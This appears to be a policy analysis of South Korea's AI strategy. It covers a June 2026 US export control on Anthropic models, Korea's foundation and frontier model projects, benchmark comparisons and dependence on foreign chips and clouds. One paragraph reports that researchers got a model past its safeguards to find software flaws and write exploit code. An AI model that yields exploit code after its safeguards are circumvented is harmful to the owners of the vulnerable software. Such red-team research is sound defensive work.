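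Lost sales are easier to demonstrate than lost investment. American cloud companies have the required certificate and still can't sell much to the Korean government. A company with fewer customers needs fewer data centers, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many fewer. The AI Basic Act is the least likely of these rules to have deterred anyone so far, since it is less than a year old and its fines have been suspended the whole time. The difficulty of getting electricity is a much better documented obstacle to data centers than any of these rules.

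## Should Korea rely on American AI models or build its own?

Twelve weeks before Ha met the American companies, he warned that Korea could lose access to American AI models. At his first press conference as vice chair, on 31 August 2026, he said that export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time, citing the US control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and that Korea had to be able to make such models itself (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha doesn't treat this as a reason to avoid American companies, and wrote on Facebook in June, before he took the post, that Korea should keep cooperating with other countries while building up its own abilities.

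### The export control of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refused fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding software flaws before attackers do.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

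The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business later took part in Ha's roundtable. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. According to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026), the news site Semafor instead attributed the order to concern that a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unnecessary, but if its account is right, Washington acted on very little evidence.

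The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Korean users of Fable 5 therefore lost it for almost three weeks, though they could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. Four Korean organizations also lost Mythos 5. *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"* (서, 2026) named them as Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the internet security agency KISA. Financial News reported that they had joined Glasswing only about ten days before the order and had barely begun to use the model. The practical damage was therefore probably small. It is unclear when they got Mythos 5 back. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but a day earlier it was still discussing its international Glasswing partners with the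 US government.

### The national foundation model project

Korea was already trying to build its own models. In June 2025 the science ministry started a competition to develop a Korean foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two were left:

- In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI company of a game developer. Motif Technologies, a startup, later took one of the vacant places.
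- In August it eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage.
- It expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027.

The main public support is computing power. The ministry is lending each of the three teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors in the second half of 2026. An official valued this at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (about $89 million) in total (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

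The January round led to a dispute over what counts as a homegrown model. Naver Cloud had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images. Naver argued that it could replace the component and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry ruled that a team had to train its model's parameters itself, and eliminated Naver even though its total score was high enough to advance. Another company's chief executive accused Upstage of adapting a Chinese model, then apologized after Upstage published its training records.

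The ministry's rule makes sense if the aim is to learn how to build models or to keep hidden flaws out of them. It has less to do with export controls, because nobody can take back a component that a company has already downloaded. Naver's model was therefore no easier to cut off than its competitors' models.

### How good are the Korean models?

In August the ministry published the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models. The firm behind the index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November.

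| Model | Developer | Score | Percentage of Fable 5.2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 100 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | 72 |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 | 57 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 54 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 48 |

The comparison is rough because the Korean teams have had three months to improve since August and the firm may have changed its tests. But none of the four models was close to the 62 or so points needed to reach 95% of Fable 5.2's score.

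The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the best index score. The team's model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the US and China, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the evaluation. If the ministry converted the scores in proportion, Motif led LG by 4 points and Upstage by 2.5. Motif could have lost that much on the other assessments, since the best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the experts' assessment and 5 points apart in the users'. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, but in October the three teams competing were still LG, SK Telecom and Upstage.

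Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif's model was less usable than the others. Usability is a fair test for a project meant to spread AI through Korean industry, but the ministry also wanted to match the world's best models, so it was odd to drop Motif's, which came closest.

### The new frontier project

On 8 September the government announced a second, much larger project. It planned to invest 4.7 trillion won in a Korean frontier model through the Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won of this would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data. The state would buy a stake instead of giving a grant, so that the public could share in any profits.

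Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the ministry first considered giving the frontier project to the two finalists of the existing competition. It dropped the idea because giving them ten times as many processors would have looked like favoritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Any Korean company can now apply. The two finalists can join the frontier project or spend 2027 adapting their own models to particular industries, with 1,000 processors each.

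Parliament approved the money on 2 December. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) gives the amount as 4.6 trillion won, while *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) gives it as 4.7 trillion. The difference may be only rounding. According to the second article, the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients around February 2027. By late October it had not decided whether to set up a new company for the project.

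The new project's target is lower than its name suggests. 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, reports an interview in which Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and said Korea could aim to come close to the best Chinese open models. He also said the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investment.

### Build, buy or become indispensable

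Bae argues that Korea should build its own models. He said in June that a country without its own AI would end up depending on someone else, Financial News reported. In September he said the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become far wider. Ha agrees, and said in August that unequal access to the best models could become a gap in national capability.

Few prominent Koreans openly argue that Korea should buy American models and stop trying to compete, but several make parts of that argument. Lee Do-kyung of Bone AI wants to combine American technology with Korean manufacturing. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association told Kim that it costs small companies too much to run their own AI systems and that the government should help them use existing services. On this view, Korea would make its money by using AI in shipyards, hospitals and banks,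 regardless of who makes the model.

Lim Jong-in, the former presidential cybersecurity adviser, argued in June that no advanced model can run without semiconductors, so Korea should use its strength in making them to become a trusted partner that keeps its access to the best AI. *Korea's blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that at the Korea Times panel in October, Lee Jun-seok suggested adding data centers and undersea cables to what Korea offers. Ha's council similarly plans to make Korea irreplaceable in the AI supply chain.

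These positions overlap. Lim told the same panel that Korea should not give up on frontier models, and Ha supports both building them and making Korea indispensable. The disagreement is mostly about how to allocate further funding.

### How likely is another cutoff?

Washington is fairly likely to restrict the newest American models again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners around the time of the Anthropic order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Models have also become more capable since June, which gives officials more to worry about.

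Anthropic has since promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. That should make Washington less likely to order a company to withdraw a model days after release. It could also mean that foreigners routinely have to wait while American officials finish their tests.

A long cutoff from all American models is much less likely. The June order covered two models from one company, and American customers lost them too. The US government also wants to sell American AI abroad, and fear of a cutoff gives foreign customers a good reason to choose another supplier.

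Korea's plans would help more if Washington blocked every American model than if it blocked only the newest security model, which is more likely. In a full block, a Korean model with half to three-quarters of the best score would let offices, banks and ministries keep doing most of their AI work. If Washington blocked only the newest security model, as in June, KISA would need a model that finds the same flaws, and a Korean model close to the best Chinese ones might not find them.

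The June order also weakens the argument that chips will protect Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory in American AI processors, yet both lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and Washington began restoring access with American organizations. Korea could threaten to withhold memory, but its own companies would lose sales and the US could respond with tariffs. Chips may still help Korea get onto a list of trusted countries if Washington makes one, which is closer to what Lim proposed.

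### Can Korea afford to keep pace?

The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha said the frontier project would cost about 16 trillion won ($12 billion), with a private share of 11 trillion. No company appears to have publicly committed to any of it. Park worries that the government will press companies to pay, and that a single company with so much capital would have a monopoly.

The processors would make training much faster. Nvidia rates a Rubin processor at up to 35 quadrillion low-precision operations per second in training. If they averaged a fifth of that rate, 10,000 of them would complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for advanced models in the AI Basic Act, in about 17 days. The same run would take more than a year and a half on the 1,000 older processors that each team has now. That helps explain why the teams told Ryu they would need a different approach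 to compete at the frontier.

One training run is only part of the cost, because developers also run many experiments beforehand and need processors to serve their users afterward. The leading American companies also have far more hardware. In San Francisco, companies discussed data centers in Korea with 2 million processors, 200 times as many as the national project would get.

The bigger difficulty is that the frontier will have advanced by next year, as Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. He urged the government to say what it wants to achieve and by when, and to consider upgrading existing models. A project that starts in March 2027 will need new processors before the end of the decade, and a future government might not pay for them. The main opposition wanted to cut the entire fund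 that the money comes from, according to 박 (2026), *예산안 처리 시한 열흘 앞…與 '820조 원안 사수' 野 '미래대응기금 전액 삭감'*.

Korea can probably afford to stay about a year behind the leading AI developers, but it can't afford to keep pace with them, as Ryu has more or less said.

### Would anyone use a Korean model?

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University questioned whether the existing competition should continue, telling The Korea Times that once Korea has a frontier model, companies and public bodies are likely to use that instead. The same argument applies to the frontier project, since users who want the best model available will often prefer an American one.

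*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes Bae's reply that industry doesn't always need a huge frontier model. A factory may do better with a smaller one that is cheap, fast, secure and suited to its work. He is probably right about many factories. But a company can also get a small model by adapting a free Chinese or American one, so a Korean developer has to offer more than a small size and a low price.

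The three teams have some routes to customers. Upstage has connected its model to the internet portal Daum, and the ministry credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial use. Neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have published figures showing how many people choose these models over ChatGPT or Claude. In the August evaluation, users gave the four models an average of 17.6 points out of 25, but the scores came from 185 volunteers and a group of professional users, so they are weak evidence of how the market will respond.

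Security may be the best market for Korean models, because its customers have the most to lose if they are cut off from American ones. In September the government chose a group led by Naver Cloud, Ha's former employer, to build a Korean model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to be the first customer for Korean AI services. Public bodies would buy commercial products instead of building their own chatbots, and young companies could show those contracts to other buyers. This is a sensible way to help startups, but if ministries exclude foreign products, American companies will object. USTR already complains about a 2025 tender that was open only to Korean bidders. Of the seven companies at the roundtable, AWS could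 lose the most, because it sells access to other companies' models as well as its own.

### Working with both the United States and China

Korea could also use Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Korea Times panel discussed this option on 28 October, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI* on 4 November.

Lim guessed that the US has 50% of the world's ability to develop frontier models, China 40% and everyone else 10%, "with each country claiming to be No. 3". He saw openings for Korea in memory, power equipment and energy storage as the US removes Chinese suppliers. But he warned that China might retaliate, as it did when South Korea accepted an American missile defense system in 2016.

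Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, distinguished consumer AI from technology with military uses. He argued that Korea could work with China on consumer AI, but should agree with the White House on the boundary between the two to avoid breaking American export controls. Lee Jun-seok warned against excluding China to please Washington, because Chinese models are much cheaper to run.

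Kim's boundary is reasonable in principle but hard to draw around a general-purpose model, because the same model can recommend shoes and look for flaws in a bank's software. Korean officials would do better to judge each use separately. A retailer that runs a Chinese model on its own servers takes a small risk, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch that copy off. A power company that does the same takes a larger risk, because nobody can reliably check a model for hidden behavior.

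If the frontier project succeeds, Korea will have spent 16 trillion won on a model roughly as good as an open-weight Chinese model it could download for free. The government's best answer is that Korea would know how to build the next model, and could use its own where it wouldn't trust a Chinese one. Chinese companies could also stop releasing their best models. These are good reasons to keep a capable team at work, but weaker reasons to spend the whole sum at once on a single model.

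### Sovereign AI on American chips

The frontier project would spend more than four-fifths of its public money on processors from Nvidia, an American company. Strictly speaking, the result would not be sovereign AI, because the US government could block the next order.

Its supporters can reply that some kinds of dependence are much more dangerous than others:

| What a Korean user relies on | What happens if Washington forbids it |
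|---|---|
| An American model over the internet | The service can stop within hours, as Fable 5 did |
| A Korean model on an American cloud | The service stops if the provider closes the account, but the owner can restart it elsewhere with a copy and enough processors |
| A Korean model on Nvidia processors in a Korean-owned data center | The model keeps running, but the owner can't easily repair or add processors |

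Owning the model and the building would give Korea months or years to react instead of hours. Nvidia also needs Korean memory, so a ban on selling its processors to Korea would be risky for both sides. Korean chips could take over some of the work, since Upstage already cooperates with FuriosaAI, but they would not end the dependence because FuriosaAI also needs foreign suppliers.

The weakest arrangement is a Korean model that exists only on an American cloud. A ministry could avoid this at little cost, and still use AWS every day, if it kept a copy of the model in Korea, reserved some processors in a Korean data center and practiced switching to them once a year.
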